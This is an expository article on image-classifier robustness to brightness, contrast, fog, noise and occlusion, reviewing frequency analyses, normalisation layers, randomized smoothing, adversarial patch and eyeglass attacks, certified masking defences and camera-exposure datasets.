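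A network can also be immune to uniform brightness shifts by design. *Harmonic Convolutional Networks based on Discrete Cosine Transform* (2020) describes a network that builds its filters from wave patterns and leaves the flat pattern out of the first block. Every remaining filter in that block has weights that sum to zero, so a uniform shift has no effect unless it clips pixel values. On pictures of objects under unfamiliar lighting, harmonic networks made fewer errors than standard convolutional ones, even when the standard networks had trained with random brightness and contrast changes. The two kinds of network differ in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of leaving out the flat pattern.

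### The Fourier account

The linear argument explains why noise training might fail to help with brightness, but not why it made networks so much worse on fog and low contrast. Yin and colleagues proposed that noise training makes a network rely more on low spatial frequencies, which fog and contrast changes corrupt most.

Fourier analysis splits a whole image into striped wave patterns, from broad bands to fine stripes, much as JPEG compression splits a block. The sixteen-pixel grid can be split in a similar way into simpler patterns of +1 and −1. It is exactly 140 times a flat pattern, plus 80 times a pattern that separates left from right, plus 10 times a pattern of alternating columns and 10 times a pattern of alternating rows. Noise with σ = 20 changes the strength of each of the sixteen possible patterns by about 20 ÷ √16 = 5, which is small next to the 80 for the coarse left-right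 difference but half the 10 for each fine pattern.

Like the grid, photographs have most of their energy at low frequencies, while independent noise has the same average energy at every frequency. Researchers therefore call noise a high-frequency corruption, although its high frequencies stand out only relative to the image. Reducing contrast multiplies every pattern except the flat one by the same factor k. With k = 0.4, the coarse pattern in the grid loses 48 and each fine one loses 6, so most of the change is at low frequency.

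The ridge penalty shows why noise training would favour coarse patterns. Suppose a pattern's strength varies across training images with standard deviation s, independently of the other patterns. For a linear scorer on the grid, training with noise of σ = 20 multiplies the weight on that pattern by s² ÷ (s² + 25). This factor is 0.996 for coarse differences with s = 80, 0.80 for s = 10, and 0.14 for faint detail with s = 2.

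To see whether real networks behave this way, Yin and colleagues made Fourier heat maps. They scaled a single wave pattern to a fixed overall size, added it to or subtracted it from each test image, and measured the error rate. They repeated this for every frequency and direction to produce a grid of error rates, with the lowest frequencies in the centre. On CIFAR-10, the ordinary network made many errors at all but the lowest frequencies. Gaussian augmentation and adversarial training greatly reduced errors at high frequencies but slightly increased them at the lowest.

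A second test used random noise restricted to a narrow band of frequencies. The ordinary network made fewer than half as many errors as the noise-trained and adversarially trained networks when the noise contained only the very lowest frequencies, but those two networks did far better when it contained only high frequencies.

Yin and colleagues also changed frequency reliance without using noise at all. They put a filter in front of a ResNet-50 and trained it on filtered ImageNet images. The low-pass filter removed fine detail, and the high-pass filter removed only the slowest variation. The accuracies, averaged over five severities for the corruptions, were:

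| Test images | No filter | Low-pass | High-pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 76.2% | 70.8% | 75.0% |
| Gaussian noise | 44.9% | 49.0% | 39.8% |
| Fog | 57.2% | 40.3% | 64.6% |
| Contrast | 44.5% | 34.7% | 49.1% |
| Brightness | 69.8% | 62.1% | 69.2% |

The results for noise, fog and contrast fit the account. Filtering out fine detail helped with noise but hurt on fog and contrast, while filtering out the most gradual variation across the image hurt on noise but helped with fog and contrast.

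This explanation fits brightness less well. As the paper defines it, the high-pass filter removes little more than the image's average level and purely horizontal or vertical stripes. A uniform shift in brightness changes only the average level, so the filter should cancel it. Yet brightening still lowered the filtered network's accuracy by 5.8 points, compared with 6.5 without the filter. Most of the accuracy loss on this benchmark therefore seems to come from something other than a uniform shift. The obvious candidates are clipping and the way the benchmark brightens coloured pixels in proportion to their values.

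In *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning*, Şirin, Hou and colleagues (2026) found the same dependence on low frequencies in networks that never trained on noise. They trained ResNet-50 on images in which texture matters more than shape, such as tissue samples, fabrics and ground surfaces. They then removed one band of frequencies at a time from the test images and found that accuracy depended mostly on a few of the lowest bands, which carry background features such as shading. The mildest level of fog reduced accuracy by up to 70%, while mild Gaussian blur, which removes fine detail, had little effect.

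When the researchers removed the lowest frequency bands from both training and test images, accuracy in fog improved by up to 40%. Some of that gain may have come from the filter removing much of the fog. Results for blur became mixed because the networks had learned to use the detail that blur destroys. The exception was the CIFAR-10 network, which relied on frequencies more evenly and was little affected by fog.

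*Promoting Shape Bias in CNNs* (2025) reports a similar trade-off in a network that gained about 14 points on noisy CIFAR-10 images but lost 6 on fog, 4 on contrast and 2 on brightness.

### Where frequency is not enough

Training on low-frequency noise can make a network worse at fog, so frequency is not the whole explanation. Yin and colleagues trained a network on "fog noise", random noise with the same average strength as fog at each frequency. The network became more resistant to individual low-frequency wave patterns but less accurate on foggy images. Its accuracy was 91% in the mildest fog and 46% in the most severe, compared with 96% and 74% for an ordinary network.

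The researchers conjecture that a network can ignore high frequencies with little loss of accuracy, but not low frequencies, because they carry too much of the useful information in photographs. They found that accuracy falls faster when a filter removes low frequencies than when it removes high ones. This supports the premise but doesn't show that it explains why robustness to noise fails to carry over.

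Another possible reason is that fog noise resembles fog only in its average strength at each frequency. Real fog also weakens the contrast of whatever lies behind it, while random noise is added to the image without reducing the image's own contrast. A network could therefore learn to tolerate added low-frequency patterns without having to recognise a faint object.

The same idea might explain the damage from contrast changes. At k = 0.1, the left-right difference in the grid falls from 80 to 8, not far above the 5 that noise with σ = 20 contributes. A network trained to ignore noise of that size might ignore the object too. This is conjecture, but it fits the finding that stronger training noise led to lower accuracy on low-contrast images. Researchers could test it by checking whether the contrast level at which accuracy starts to collapse depends on the strength of the training noise,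 as it should if the explanation is right.

Other experiments cast doubt on the idea that robustness comes simply from a shift towards low frequencies. *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness* (2023) measured which frequencies people and networks need by adding noise to one band at a time. The networks used a band two to four times as wide as the human one. Adversarial training improved robustness but made the band even wider, whereas a simple shift would have moved it to lower frequencies without widening it.

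Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*, studied networks trained to match activity in the human visual cortex. The more robust of these networks relied more on low frequencies. The researchers also trained other networks to rely on low frequencies directly, by scrambling the remaining frequencies in some of the training images. This changed frequency reliance much more than training on brain data had, but improved adversarial robustness only modestly. They conclude that the change in the networks trained on brain data is probably a by-product of learning more human-like representations. The study concerns adversarial attacks, so it doesn't show that frequency plays an equally small part in robustness to fog or random noise.

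The loss of accuracy on fog and contrast is also avoidable. In *FastDINOv2*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) added Gaussian noise to one random square of each training image. They trained a vision transformer with DINOv2, a method that needs no labels, and tested it on a hundred ImageNet classes. Accuracy under Gaussian noise rose from 22% to 49%. Accuracy on brightness, contrast and fog rose by only about two points each, and clean accuracy rose by 0.6 points. A plausible reason accuracy didn't fall on fog and contrast is that fine detail in the clean part of each image remained useful, so training did less to stop the network from using it.

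Researchers have only begun to trace these effects through the layers of a network. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Suppress and Diversify*, compared the internal features of a ResNet-18 on clean and corrupted images, dividing each feature's change by the change in the image. Under both Gaussian noise and fog, the share of features that stayed stable fell from the early layers to the deep ones. They then switched off either the more stable or the less stable half of the first layer's features. Across fifteen corruptions, the network lost less accuracy when it kept the stable half. But they ranked the features by stability separately for each corruption, so the experiment doesn't show whether the same features stay stable under noise and fog, which an explanation of transfer would need to establish.

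### Occlusion removes evidence

Noise distorts the evidence at every pixel, but combining pixels can recover much of that evidence. With σ = 20, the average of the grid's eight bright pixels is typically off by only 20 ÷ √8, or about 7. An opaque cover removes all the evidence from the pixels it hides, so combining pixels cannot recover it.

Covering part of an object can lower the edge scorer's score by removing evidence for the object, and some covers also add evidence against it. The four central pixels contribute 280 of the score of 1,280. A grey square over them contributes nothing, so the score falls to 1,000. A cover that is white on the left and black on the right also removes the 280, but it contributes −510 of its own, so the score falls to 490.

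An occluder also changes pixels in a way that is almost absent from noisy training images. The grey square lowers one pixel by 92 levels and the one below it by 72. Gaussian noise with σ = 20 changes a given pixel by more than 80 levels only about once in 16,000 draws, and it doesn't shift neighbouring pixels together. The Fourier account doesn't give a clear prediction for occlusion either, because a solid occluder changes low frequencies with its broad area and high frequencies with its sharp edges.

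Noise training might help slightly with occlusion. If two pixels carry the same evidence, the ridge penalty is lower when the scorer gives each a weight of 1 than when it gives one a weight of 2 and the other 0. With equal weights, the scorer keeps half the evidence if something covers one of the pixels. In photographs, however, pixels that carry the same evidence are mostly neighbours, and an occluding object tends to hide neighbours together.

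Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) found in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* that a large part of the problem in real networks comes from false evidence added by the cover. They blacked out patches of 16 by 16 pixels in ImageNet pictures. As the number of patches grew, a ResNet-50 increasingly predicted a few unrelated classes, such as "maze" and "crossword puzzle", which resemble the pattern of black squares. Its predictions changed quickly even when they covered the least important regions first. With a quarter of the image covered, its predictions were mostly unrelated to the original object.

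With a vision transformer, researchers can delete the hidden patches instead of painting them black. Jain and colleagues found that a transformer treated this way kept its original prediction, or chose a related class, even with large parts of the image missing. The visible patches evidently still contained enough evidence. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) gives further examples of the contrast between deleting patches and blacking them out.

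The comparison involves two different architectures, but Jain and colleagues also retrained the ResNet with half the patches blacked out at random, and its predictions then changed much less. The same network could handle the missing evidence once it had learned to ignore black squares. Outside the laboratory, no one specifies which patches to delete, so the classifier has to distinguish the object from whatever covers it.

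The colour of the cover can also bias a classifier toward a particular wrong answer. *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2022) reports that blacking out part of the picture often changed the prediction from prairie grouse to black grouse, and from bee eater to kite or vulture. Networks trained on images partly covered by grey rectangles were very robust to grey covers, although they could still use the shape of the covered region to make their predictions.

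### What normalisation layers can cancel

Most image networks contain normalisation layers, which subtract a mean from their inputs and divide by a standard deviation. Whether these layers remove changes in brightness and contrast depends on where the mean and standard deviation come from.

Instance normalisation computes the mean and standard deviation from the image being classified, separately for each channel (*Arbitrary Style Transfer in Real-time with Adaptive Instance Normalization*, 2017). If a change turns every pixel x into kx + b, with k positive, each first-layer filter's output also becomes k times its old value plus a constant, except near the border. Subtracting the new mean removes the constant, and dividing by the new standard deviation removes k. The cancellation is exact unless clipping or rounding has already removed detail. It fails for a shadow or uneven fog, which changes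 some parts of the image more than others.

Batch normalisation, the more common kind in image classifiers, subtracts averages taken over a batch of images during training, but at test time it usually subtracts fixed averages from the training data. Subtracting a fixed number can't remove a shift that was not in the training data, so the layer only rescales the shift.

*COD10K-C* (2026) tests programs that locate camouflaged animals and other hidden objects. Under fog they kept about 97% of their clean score, while Gaussian noise reduced one model's score from 0.734 to 0.566. The paper attributes part of the resistance to brightness and contrast changes to batch normalisation. This explanation is doubtful because batch normalisation with fixed averages does not make a model invariant to such changes. The resistance more likely comes from the learned weights, the training data or the mildness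 of the changes.

Instance normalisation removes differences in overall brightness and contrast, which sometimes help tell classes apart. *Batch-Instance Normalization for Adaptively Style-Invariant Neural Networks* (2018) warns that it may dilute information needed for recognition, which is one reason it has been more common in image generation.

When part of an image is occluded, normalisation can distort the uncovered pixels too. The original grid has a mean of 140 and a standard deviation of about 81, so its darkest pixel, 40, normalises to −1.23. A black square over the four central pixels lowers the mean to 105 and raises the standard deviation to 95. The darkest uncovered pixel is still 40, but it now normalises to −0.68.

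## Do proofs and adversarial defences cover occlusion and lighting?

Proofs and adversarial defences cover occlusion and lighting only when researchers design them to. Some defences come with a proof that a classifier's label cannot change while the image stays within a stated distance of the original. By the usual measures, even a modest brightness shift or a small opaque object moves the image far beyond that distance. Other proofs cover patches that hide part of an image, or changes in brightness and contrast, but each holds only for its own kind of change.

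### The radius of randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing turns a classifier f into a vote. The program adds fresh Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to many copies of an image, runs f on each copy, and returns the most common label. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) credits Cohen and colleagues with the 2019 theorem that this label stays the same for every image within a certain distance, called the certified radius. In the form used by Niazi, Anani and colleagues (2026), in *Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations*, the radius is

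R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

where p is the share of noisy copies that receive the winning label. Distance means the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values. Nobody can compute p exactly, so the program estimates it from a sample and uses a lower bound that holds with, say, 99.9% confidence. If that bound is not above one half, the image gets no guarantee.

The proof considers the worst case among all classifiers that give label A to a share p of the noisy copies. A's share falls fastest when the classifier's boundary is flat and at right angles to the change. A change of length r then reduces the share to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ), which reaches one half when r = σΦ⁻¹(p). Ford and colleagues gave the same distance for a linear classifier with an error rate of 1 − p. Here it holds for any network, because it describes the vote and not the network's own boundary.

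If σ = 0.5, p = 0.99 and pixel values run from 0 to 1, then R is about 1.16, because Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33. Adding b to every value of a 224 by 224 colour image moves it a distance of b√150,528, or about 388b. The guarantee therefore covers a brightness shift of up to about 0.003, which is less than one grey level (1/255). It also covers changing one pixel by half the range in all three channels (a distance of 0.87), but not two pixels (1.22).

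More noise and more samples do not help much. With σ = 1 and 100,000 noisy copies that all receive the same label, the radius at 99.9% confidence is about 3.8, which covers a shift of two and a half grey levels.

When adversarial training limits the change in each pixel value to 8/255, it allows a uniform brightness shift of up to 8 grey levels, compared with about 26 for ImageNet-C's mildest brightening. An opaque obstacle fits within this limit only if it matches everything behind it to within 8 levels. A see-through cover that differs from the background by 100 levels would have to be at least 92% transparent. Even within the limit, adversarial training does not prove that a classifier is robust.

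| Change to a 224 by 224 colour image | Distance | Largest change to one value | Within R = 1.16? | Within 8/255? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All values up by half a grey level | 0.76 | 0.5 levels | Yes | Yes |
| All values up by 8 levels | 12.2 | 8 levels | No | Yes |
| ImageNet-C's mildest brightening of a grey picture | 38.8 | 26 levels | No | No |
| One pixel changed by half the range | 0.87 | 128 levels | Yes | No |
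| A 32 by 32 square, 64 levels from what it hides | 13.9 | 64 levels | No | No |

A change larger than R may still leave the label unchanged, because R is just the distance within which the proof guarantees the label. At σ = 0.5, a typical noisy copy is about 194 away from the original, yet 99% of these copies in the example receive the winning label. The radius is only 1.16 because the guarantee must hold even in the most harmful direction.

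How a smoothed classifier behaves beyond its radius depends on its training. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* notes that smoothing tends to work poorly unless the base classifier can handle Gaussian noise, so developers train it with Gaussian augmentation. In ordinary classifiers, that training did not reliably improve robustness to brightness shifts or occlusion.

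Niazi and colleagues argue that standard smoothing mostly certifies robustness to changes that do not occur in reality. For each test image, they found the 500 nearest training images, then added strong noise in the directions in which those images differ and none in other directions. When detecting smiles in celebrity photographs with σ = 1, this method correctly classified and certified 86% of images, a measure known as certified accuracy. Standard smoothing scored 45%, and its predictions collapsed to "no smile".

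The comparison is somewhat biased towards the new method, because the same σ produces noise of different sizes and the networks were not trained on noise. Tests with noise of matched size suggest that the choice of direction matters too. The certified region may include some lighting changes if the neighbours differ in lighting, but the method gives no figure for a particular brightness shift or occlusion. The proof also uses the noise shape computed from the original image even after the image is altered, but a deployed system would have only the altered image.

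### Adversarial glasses and stickers

Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik (2019), in *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification*, tested whether these defences also work when an object covers a small part of the image. They digitally simulated objects that someone could print and put in front of a camera. In each attack, the attacker knows the network and computes the colours inside the covered region to cause an error.

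The first attack used eyeglass frames that covered 6.5% of the pixels in a face photograph. The ordinary network recognised ten people with 98.9% accuracy. Under strong attacks, even the best adversarially trained networks fell below 40% accuracy, and they scored below 70% on clean photographs. Smoothed networks fell below 20% under fairly weak attacks and often to nearly zero under strong ones.

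The defences worked against the attacks they were built for. When the attacker could change every pixel by up to 8 grey levels, one adversarially trained network kept 74% accuracy, while the ordinary network fell to 0%. Under changes with a total length of 3, one smoothed network kept 83%, compared with 3% for the ordinary network. The defences therefore failed on eyeglass frames more because the frames change the image in a different way from those attacks than because the training failed.

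The second attack put small rectangular stickers on 40 pictures of stop signs. After 1,000 steps of optimisation, accuracy was 25% for the ordinary network, 42.5% for the best adversarially trained one and 62.5% for the best smoothed one. Smoothing did much better here than on faces. Its proof cannot explain this because, with σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, it only covers changes within a radius of 0.58, and turning a single black pixel white is a change of 1.73. The result is less certain than the one for faces, because smoothing gave inconsistent results and Wu and colleagues had to average five runs.

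The researchers trained networks on images with rectangular occlusions. For each training image, the program slid a grey rectangle across the picture to find the position that raised the loss most. It then used projected gradient descent to choose colours inside the rectangle that raised the loss further, and trained the network to give the right label. On stop signs, the most robust version kept 90.5% accuracy after 1,000 attack steps. This training also worked much better than the other defences against the eyeglass frames, which are not rectangular, and it worked against triangular and heart-shaped covers.

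A third attack used a square patch designed to make the network recognise a chosen person. The table gives accuracy on faces by the share of the image the patch covered. For the adversarially trained network, the limit on pixel changes was raised in stages to 16 grey levels. The rectangles used in training covered about 10% of the image.

| Defence | No patch | 5% | 10% | 20% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
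| None | 99% | 81% | 41% | 10% | 6% |
| Adversarial training | 94% | 48% | 34% | 24% | 19% |
| Smoothing, σ = 1 | 99% | 62% | 36% | 25% | 16% |
| Training on rectangles | 99% | 99% | 98% | 81% | 24% |

With a 5% patch, all eight adversarially trained networks and two of the three smoothed networks did worse than the undefended one. Lower clean accuracy explains part of this for some networks, but one that scored 98% without a patch fell to 52% with it. The same defences helped against larger patches, and on traffic signs the best of them also helped at 5%. Training on rectangles gave far better protection, but it failed once the patch was much larger than the rectangles.

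That training reduced accuracy across all types of traffic sign from 98.7% to 92.5% for the version that did best on stop signs, and to 95.8% for a version with a faster search for the rectangle's position. Clean accuracy on faces hardly changed, but the face networks gained almost no robustness to attacks on every pixel. At 2 grey levels, they scored between 33% and 41%, compared with 44% for the ordinary network, and at 8 levels all of them scored zero. The training helped somewhat against these attacks on traffic signs, where accuracy at 4 levels rose from 62% to between 77% and 80%.

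### Proofs against patches

Training on rectangles does not prove that a classifier will resist patches the researchers did not try. A proof has to hold for every position of the patch and every value its pixels can take. *Minority Reports Defense* (McCoyd, Park and colleagues, 2020) solves this by covering the patch up. It assumes a single square patch of known maximum size, such as 5 by 5 pixels, slides a 7 by 7 grey square across the image one pixel at a time, and classifies the image at each position. Wherever the patch is, nine neighbouring positions of the grey square hide it completely, so the attacker cannot influence those nine predictions. If two different labels each win such a block of nine, the program raises an alarm.

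PatchCleanser (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2022) also recovers the right label. It uses a set of black masks, placed so that wherever a permitted patch appears, at least one mask hides it. Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026) explain in *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* that a certificate requires the classifier to label the clean image correctly under every pair of masks. With 36 masks, that makes 666 masked images, including those with a single mask.

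Suppose an image meets this condition and an attacker adds a patch. The program first applies each mask singly:

- The mask that hides the patch produces the same picture as it would on the clean image, so the classifier gives the right label. It still does so when the program adds any second mask.
- Another mask may leave the patch visible and produce a wrong label. Adding the mask that hides the patch then brings back the right label, so the wrong label does not survive every second mask.

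If all the single masks give the same label, that label is correct. If they give different labels, the program returns a minority label only when that label stays the same under every second mask, and otherwise returns the majority label. The returned label is correct in both of these cases.

The certificate therefore reduces a question about every possible patch to a finite test with black squares. A classifier that performs poorly on images with black squares gets few certificates, however good it is otherwise. Saxena and colleagues found this on German traffic signs, with patches covering 2.4% of the image. Networks with 98% to 99% clean accuracy earned certificates on only 1.7% and 4.8% of the test images. The masks were big enough to hide the digits on a speed limit sign, and the smaller network earned no certificates on the 651 speed limit images. After training on pairs of masks, with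 extra weight on the centre, certified accuracy rose to 53.5% for the smaller network and 60.0% for a ResNet-50. The defended ResNet-50's accuracy on clean images fell from 96.1% to 93.7%.

*A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) reports that PatchCleanser reaches 83.9% clean accuracy on ImageNet and 62.1% certified accuracy for a patch covering 2% of the image. *CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) lists 64.9% for a later method with occlusion-based training and reports 75.5% for its own method, which needs only one round of masks.

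The 75.5% is not comparable, because Lyu and colleagues prove only that enough masks hide every patch, not that the vote returns the right label. In their main tests, six masks hide any patch. If the masks disagree, the program picks a label with exactly six votes if there is one, and otherwise takes the majority. If three more masks hide enough of the patch to restore the right label, that label has nine votes and can lose to a wrong label with more votes. The strongest of these ImageNet results with a full proof of recovery is therefore about 65%.

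Patch detection can be proved for more images than recovery of the true label. If the classifier keeps the true label under each mask on its own, a patch that causes an error must also cause a disagreement between predictions, because the mask that hides the patch restores the true label. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2025) extends this proof to images on which some masks cause errors, if the classifier makes those errors with low confidence. For 2% patches on ImageNet, the method narrowed the gap between clean and certified accuracy from 9.1 percentage points to 0.1. However, the user gets a warning instead of a label, and some harmless images also trigger warnings.

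These certificates apply to clean images that the developer has tested, but a system in use may receive images that already carry a patch. Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MRCert*, show that earlier masking methods can never certify such an image if the patch fools the undefended classifier. Their method uses up to four masks at once and achieves 35.1% certified accuracy on patched ImageNet images. The patches are only 16 pixels wide and cover about half a percent of a 224 by 224 image.

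### Proofs for brightness and contrast

Smoothing can also cover brightness changes if it randomises the brightness. *TSS* (Li, Rimanic and colleagues, 2020) draws one random number β for each copy of the image, from a normal distribution with standard deviation τ, and adds it to every pixel. If an attacker has already shifted the image by b, the total shift is b + β, so the attack only moves the centre of a one-dimensional bell curve. The guarantee then covers any shift smaller than τΦ⁻¹(p), with no division by 388. At τ = 0.5, a 79% vote covers shifts of up to 0.4 in either direction, over a hundred times what noise on separate pixels could cover with a 99% vote.

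On 500 ImageNet pictures, Li and colleagues' smoothed networks had a certified accuracy of 70.0% against brightness shifts of up to 40% of the pixel range. An attack using random shifts within that limit cut an ordinary network's accuracy from 74.4% to 19.6%. When contrast and brightness both changed by up to 40%, certified accuracy was 61.4%, and the ordinary network's accuracy under attack was 1.2%. The smoothed networks had trained on the same kinds of change, so these results are not evidence that robustness to noise transfers to brightness or contrast.

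The proof assumes that the shift is the same everywhere in the image and that no values clip. Real photographs often break these assumptions. A shadow may darken only half the picture, and clipping erases texture that no later shift can restore. The certificate therefore does not strictly apply to ImageNet-C's brightness images, even at strengths within the 40% range, because values clip and the colour channels shift by unequal amounts. The benchmark's contrast images fall outside the range because even the mildest level multiplies contrast by 0.4, and the lowest multiplier the certificate covers is 0.6.

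Later work has done more to cover new kinds of change than to raise these figures. *GSmooth* (2022) added certificates for defocus, zoom and rotational blur and for pixelation. *General Lipschitz* (2023) reports about 60% for the methods it compares on contrast and brightness together, over the same range. Combining several kinds of change still lowers certified accuracy. It fell to 32.8% on ImageNet when Li and colleagues allowed mild blur, small movements of the image, and brightness and contrast changes of up to 20%.

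### Designed covers and ordinary ones

A classifier passes a worst-case test only if no permitted cover can cause an error. Ordinary covers, such as branches, hands and parked cars, are not designed to fool it. But if a plain black square over a sign causes an error, the classifier has also failed the worst-case test for that size and position, because an attacker could use a black square.

Adversarial eyeglass frames caused errors, but this does not show that ordinary glasses would. The errors are also compatible with Laugros and colleagues' finding that adversarial training made little difference for small plain squares.

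A proof against patches holds whatever the patch contains, so it also covers ordinary occlusion by a leaf or a splash of mud, provided that the whole object fits inside the permitted square. On a 224 by 224 image, a square covering 2% of the area is about 32 pixels wide, so a lamp post that runs from top to bottom does not fit, however thin it is. The proof applies to the classifier together with its masking procedure, not to the network alone.

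An ordinary cover can lower accuracy more than a designed one if it is larger or hides the decisive part of the image. In Saxena and colleagues' tests, designed patches of 25 pixels at random positions lowered the smaller network's accuracy from 97.9% to 76.1%. A plain black mask of 81 pixels over the centre of the sign lowered it to between 41% and 50%.

Worst-case and ordinary tests give much closer results for brightness than for patches, because an attacker chooses only one number and a tester can try the whole range. On Li and colleagues' ordinary ImageNet network, choosing the shift adversarially lowered accuracy only from 19.6% to 18.4%. With a 32 by 32 colour patch, the attacker chooses 3,072 numbers and a position, and a tester can't try every combination.

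## How much do brightness changes cost, and when?

A brightness change can barely affect a classifier's accuracy or eliminate most of it. ImageNet-C's brightening lowered an ordinary ResNet-50's accuracy by 6.5 points, while the most harmful shifts Li and colleagues found, whether brighter or darker, lowered a similar network's by 55 points. The drop also depends on how varied the lighting was in the training photographs and on whether software or a camera changed the brightness.

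### Two small classifiers

*AgroVisNet* (Mandal, Ahmed and Syfullah, 2026) describes a small network that recognises diseases of radish, potato and pointed gourd in phone photographs. The network labels 99.6% of unaltered test images correctly. The researchers applied five corruptions to those images, each at five severities, without retraining the network.

| Corruption | Average accuracy | Average drop (points) | Accuracy at level 5 |
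|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG | 91.9% | 7.7 | 67.8% |
| Blur | 90.4% | 9.2 | 64.1% |
| Darkening | 65.9% | 33.7 | 23.2% |
| Noise | 63.4% | 36.2 | 20.2% |
| Brightening | 56.4% | 43.2 | 23.9% |

This network could have seemed robust to anyone who tested only compression and blur. Noise did little harm up to level 2, where accuracy was 97.1%, but accuracy fell to 67.3% at level 3. Brightening lowered accuracy by nine percentage points at level 1. Darkening and brightening did about equal damage at level 5, but over the first four levels the network averaged 77% accuracy on darkened images and 65% on brightened ones. Mandal and colleagues number their levels but don't give the amounts in grey levels, so these results can't be matched to ImageNet-C's levels.

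The lighting during data collection probably explains much of the weakness. Mandal and colleagues photographed each plant under lights arranged to keep out direct sunlight and avoid overexposure, then evened out the brightness between sessions. During training, they varied the contrast by up to 10% but never the brightness. Nearly every training image had similar lighting, so nothing in training pushed the network to ignore brightness. They give this explanation in the paper and extend it to noise, which was also missing from the training images, but they did not test it by retraining the network on varied lighting.

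A developer cannot detect the problem with a clean test set from the same sessions. When the researchers removed all the random changes to the training images in a separate experiment, clean accuracy rose from 99.04% to 99.20%, a difference of three test images. A developer who looked only at clean accuracy would have no reason to keep those changes, let alone add brightness changes.

Yang, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Time Optical Priors for Wireless Capsule Endoscopy Classification*, found a very different pattern. Their classifiers label pictures from a camera pill that a patient swallows. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a random image of a given class gets a higher score for that class than a random image of another class, averaged over the classes. Guessing gives 0.5. One classifier uses only the colour image, and another was also trained with a map of where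 blood is likely, computed from each pixel's redness.

| Test images | Colour image only | With blood map |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.751 | 0.797 |
| 20% darker | 0.748 | 0.775 |
| 20% brighter | 0.755 | 0.782 |
| JPEG, quality 25 | 0.718 | 0.798 |
| Noise, σ = 0.05 | 0.738 | 0.674 |
| Noise, σ = 0.10 | 0.593 | 0.492 |

Brightness changes hardly affected the colour-only classifier, but noise of σ = 0.10 (between ImageNet-C's two mildest levels) removed most of its advantage over guessing. The classifier with the blood map did slightly worse under brightness changes and no better than guessing under the same noise. Yang and colleagues explain that noise in the pixels carries over directly into the map. Two classifiers trained on the same pictures can therefore differ in how well they tolerate brightness changes and noise, because they use different features.

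The lighting during data collection may matter here too. The pill's lamps light the centre of the picture more than the edges. In Yang and colleagues' approximation, the corners receive about 14% as much light as the centre. The training images therefore include the same kinds of tissue in bright and dim light, whereas the crop photographs were evenly lit. This would explain the stability under brightness changes, though the experiment doesn't isolate this cause.

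The contrast between the crop and endoscopy classifiers is probably smaller than it looks. If 20% means a fifth of the pixel range, the change is 51 grey levels, the same as ImageNet-C's second level. The endoscopy test includes nothing stronger, and the scores come from a single training run. AUC can also stay the same when accuracy drops. Brightening every pixel by 20 added 320 to the output of the linear scorer that totals all sixteen pixels. If every test image's score rises by 320, the ranking and the AUC stay the same, but a fixed threshold now gives the label to images that should not have it.

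### Photographing the same pictures again

Both of these tests altered finished image files. In *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*, Baek, Park and colleagues (2024) changed the light and the camera settings instead. They showed 2,000 pictures from 200 ImageNet categories on a large screen in a dark room and photographed each one many times, with two ceiling lamps on or off. Their dataset, ImageNet-ES, has 202,000 photographs.

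The researchers varied three camera settings. Shutter speed sets how long light reaches the sensor, aperture sets how wide the lens opens, and ISO sets how strongly the camera amplifies the signal. The test half of the dataset uses three values of each, which gives 27 combinations:

- shutter: 1/4, 1/60 and 1/1000 of a second
- aperture: f/5, f/9 and f/16, where a larger number means a smaller opening
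- ISO: 250, 2,000 and 16,000

The longest shutter time with the widest aperture lets in 2,560 times as much light as the shortest with the narrowest, and the highest ISO amplifies the signal 64 times as much as the lowest. Many of the photographs are therefore close to black or white. The camera also took five shots of each picture with automatic exposure, which sets all three.

A screen gives off its own light, so room lamps affect photos of it less than photos of most objects. Baek, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models*, therefore printed the 1,000 test pictures on plastic sheets and photographed them under six lamp arrangements, with the same camera settings. They call this dataset ImageNet-ES Diverse. The table gives accuracy for five of the twelve classifiers they tested. "Manual" is the average over all 27 combinations.

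| Classifier | Original files | Screen, automatic | Screen, manual | Prints, automatic | Prints, manual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 86.0% | 32.1% | 50.4% | 17.6% | 12.0% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 88.2% | 51.8% | 58.3% | 21.8% | 14.0% |
| SwinV2-B | 91.9% | 60.0% | 65.5% | 30.8% | 18.5% |
| OpenCLIP-h | 94.9% | 79.0% | 77.6% | 45.5% | 29.3% |
| DINOv2-g | 94.7% | 84.3% | 79.8% | 62.8% | 35.3% |

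These losses are far larger than those on ImageNet-C's brightness images. Photographing a picture on a screen does little to reduce accuracy by itself, since ResNet-50 reached 80.1% on ImageNet-ES with the best manual settings. Most of the 54 points it lost under automatic exposure therefore came from the camera's settings.

On the screen pictures, most classifiers did worse with automatic exposure than their average across manual settings, but on the prints all of them did better. The manual average depends heavily on how many extreme combinations of settings the researchers included and on how much light the subject gives off, so the screen result doesn't show that automatic exposure is worse than choosing settings at random.

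Automatic exposure kept accuracy fairly steady when the room lighting changed. Switching the lamps on or off changed accuracy on the screen pictures by only 2.4 to 4.4 points, depending on the classifier. With a fixed manual setting, the difference could reach 18.2 points. However, the smaller classifiers' accuracy was low under automatic exposure. Camera makers design automatic exposure to produce pictures that look good to people, and Baek and colleagues found that some of the photographs ResNet-50 classified best were so pale that people struggled to make out the object.

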